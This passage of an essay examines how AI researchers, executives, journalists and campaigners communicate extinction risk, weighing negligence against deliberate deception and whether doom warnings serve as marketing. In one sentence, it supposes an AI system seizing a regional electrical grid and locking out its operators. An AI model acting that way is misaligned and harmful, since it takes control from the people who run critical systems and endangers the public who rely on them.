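The second and third questions are hard to answer when the audience is mixed. Coxon's posts reached investors, officials, AI researchers who already knew their colleagues' estimates, and teenagers who had never thought about the subject. No wording would have left all of them with the same belief, and they faced different decisions. An official deciding whether to require safety tests needs to know how the danger might arise. A teenager choosing a career may only need to know that most of the people who give these warnings still think humanity will probably survive the next ten years. A speaker can reasonably be expected to think about the people most likely to rely on her words, but she will have to guess who they are.

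The fourth question also requires some charity, because a guest on live television has only seconds to answer, while an author has months to revise a report. An editor may also later cut the clearer half of the guest's sentence.

### Reassuring statements

Most members of the AAAI panel seem to have agreed with the phrase "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", but David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that proposed it, did not rule out a chain reaction within decades. The public would probably have inferred that the experts agreed and that the reassurance covered their own lifetimes. Few people in 2009 faced a decision that depended on this, but research funders could choose whether to pay for work on controlling advanced AI, and they would have wanted to know about the dissent. The chairs could have described it in one sentence. The phrase was therefore misleading, but probably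 through negligence, since members had spoken openly in Pasadena about how widely their forecasts varied.

Coxon's description of executives who "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", as Welch quotes him, is much more serious if it is accurate. An executive might privately put the chance of catastrophe at 20% but tell an interviewer that AI, like any powerful technology, carries risks that his company takes seriously. Viewers would think of risks like those of cars or medicines. Voters and employees would want to know his estimate, and stating it would have taken fewer words. He would be misleading people deliberately. But that conclusion depends entirely on what he privately believes, and Coxon named nobody. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026) reports that AI leaders used to be very cautious in public and had become more direct in recent months. This fits Coxon's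 account, but the leaders may instead have become more direct because they were more worried.

Amodei's CNN interview of September 2026 is a fairer test, because his earlier public estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from 10 to 25%. According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he now thought that "a 10% chance" made the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" if the industry takes the right path, and could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one.

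This is useful to anyone deciding on policy, since it explains what the danger depends on. But Amodei didn't say how likely he thought each path was. Suppose he gave the right path an 80% chance, with a 2% risk of disaster, and the wrong path a 20% chance, with a 50% risk. The overall risk would be about 12%. A viewer who remembered only "very low" would think he had become much less worried. If his overall estimate hadn't changed, he could have prevented this by saying so. He also said that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology. He may well believe this, but it suits a company that wants to stay ahead.

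"Only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction" is false, so the four questions don't apply to it. The University College London survey asked researchers what one thing worried them most, and about 3% of answers named existential risk. A journalist who drops "most" commits what Saul calls a negligent falsehood. The accurate version can still mislead. Readers told that "only 3% named extinction as their top worry" will tend to infer that the other 97% are unconcerned, and a legislator weighing expert opinion would want to know that the survey didn't ask how likely researchers thought extinction was. Adding that takes one more sentence. The person making the claim may sincerely believe that researchers are calm. The survey team is well placed to correct the mistake, as Mebane did with Benford's law.

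### A campaign about jobs and children

Suppose campaigners who mainly fear extinction talk only about jobs and children, as the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues might encourage them to do. What they say may be accurate and sincere, but a parent who hears it will infer that the campaign's main purpose is to protect children. She will then have a false belief about the campaigners, though not about AI.

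Whether she would want to know this depends on what the organisers ask her to do. If she signs a petition for a law that would make chatbots safer for children, she gets what she wanted, and the organisers' other motives may not matter to her. People in political coalitions often support the same bill for different reasons. If she gives money or volunteers every weekend, she has more reason to ask what the organisers will do with her support, and whether they would drop children's safety in exchange for stricter rules on the most advanced models.

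One sentence about extinction on the campaign's website or petition would be enough to inform her. Publishing the strategy elsewhere isn't enough, because Schneider's hierarchy of soundbites, articles and books only works if people know the longer versions exist.

### "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade"

Coxon's sentence began with "The people building AI earnestly believe that", so it contains a claim about AI and a claim about AI workers. He evidently believed the claim about AI, since he later told the BBC there was "a strong chance" of humanity's end without a slowdown. Readers probably inferred that extinction by 2030 was a serious possibility and that most AI workers thought so.

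The claim about AI workers is the more misleading one. "The people building AI" sounds like nearly all of them, but sceptics work at several of the companies, and Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in the stakes. Hubinger's reply made this worse by calling Coxon "correct" while giving a figure of more than 10% for the next decade, to 2036. A reader who combined the two posts could easily conclude that a senior Anthropic researcher saw a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which Hubinger hadn't said.

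Coxon could have been clearer by writing that many of his colleagues at Anthropic feared extinction, giving his own probability of it, and adding that current models couldn't cause it, as he told CNN soon afterwards. His wording looks negligent under Saul's categories, but nothing suggests that he wanted readers to believe something he considered false.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains instead that Coxon's posts are vague and unproven, because he named no project that someone could shut down, published no emails and proposed no legislation. She expects the posts to cause more anxiety than change. She is right that they give an official little to act on, though Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

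Coxon wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, but that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The lack of a scenario doesn't refute the warning, since a chess novice can be sure that a grandmaster will beat her without predicting the moves. But the comparison assumes that AI will be far more capable than people and opposed to them, which is what sceptics doubt. Specific scenarios also give people something to check. For example, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, examined nuclear war and concluded that AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if countries built AI into those systems.

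### Whether warnings of doom are advertising

Some critics think that warnings like Coxon's exaggerate the danger in ways that help the industry. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering flotations that could value them at about a trillion dollars. He argues that companies that valuable need to be selling extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He also points out that prominent people called for a pause in March 2023, warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

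The order of events doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, since ChatGPT's success could also have attracted it. Serazio has also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and those he describes advertise help with book clubs, eulogies and children's fan letters. If warnings of doom appealed to ordinary customers, we might expect the companies to mention them in their advertisements. The warnings may still appeal to investors, who care more about how powerful the technology will become than how pleasant it is to use.

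Talk of doom may also help AI companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help "recruit certain types of folks". This is plausible because someone who fears extinction may want to work where she thinks she can prevent it. But such recruits would be sincere, and a company full of them would issue warnings even if its managers didn't want publicity.

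Ball makes the broader charge that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. Under this myth, he argues, a warning about their inventions also serves as praise for their genius. He illustrates the resulting deference with Geoffrey Hinton's appearance on the BBC programme *Newsnight* the day after Coxon resigned. When Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wants people to challenge this framing, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

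Ball is right that journalists should ask where such a figure comes from. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics or nuclear command. But his own examples count against the claim that the industry invented the story. The people he names as having given the warning before Coxon were a philosopher (Bostrom), a physicist (Hawking) and two leaders of a nonprofit (Soares and Yudkowsky). The companies may have spread the idea and profited from it, but it was older than any of them. Ball also thinks the makers of AI now seem to believe their own myth. If so, he is accusing them of being wrong and self-important, but not of lying.

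Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, wrote that Coxon "is exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", according to Talking Points Memo. Coxon's sincerity doesn't answer this charge, because it concerns the evidence about AI. Marcus still found Coxon's account of how OpenAI and Anthropic think "disconcerting (and plausible)". Someone can therefore reject Coxon's timetable and accept his description of two companies taking reckless risks.

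Talking Points Memo adds that the fear of extinction makes every other harm look trivial. Its example is an AI system that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks out the operators, a catastrophe from which people would probably recover. Officials could plan for that without settling whether AI might kill everyone. The article also criticises people on the left who reflexively dismissed Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare them.

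Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio answers that the risks can be real even if the warnings help to sell AI. A burglar alarm manufacturer profits when people fear burglars, but we can't infer from this how many burglars there are, or whether the manufacturer fears them too. Similarly, a financial motive can't settle whether a warning about AI is true, which depends on AI itself, or whether it is honest, which depends on what the speaker believes.

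A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a statement. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the publicity helps either way. A listener who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should move only to about 11% on hearing the warning. Now suppose an employee who has to give up her shares to speak has a 30% chance of giving the warning if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. Her warning should move the same listener from 10% to 40%. Likewise, if a chipmaker's chief executive would call the danger negligible whatever the evidence showed, hearing him say so should hardly change anyone's mind.
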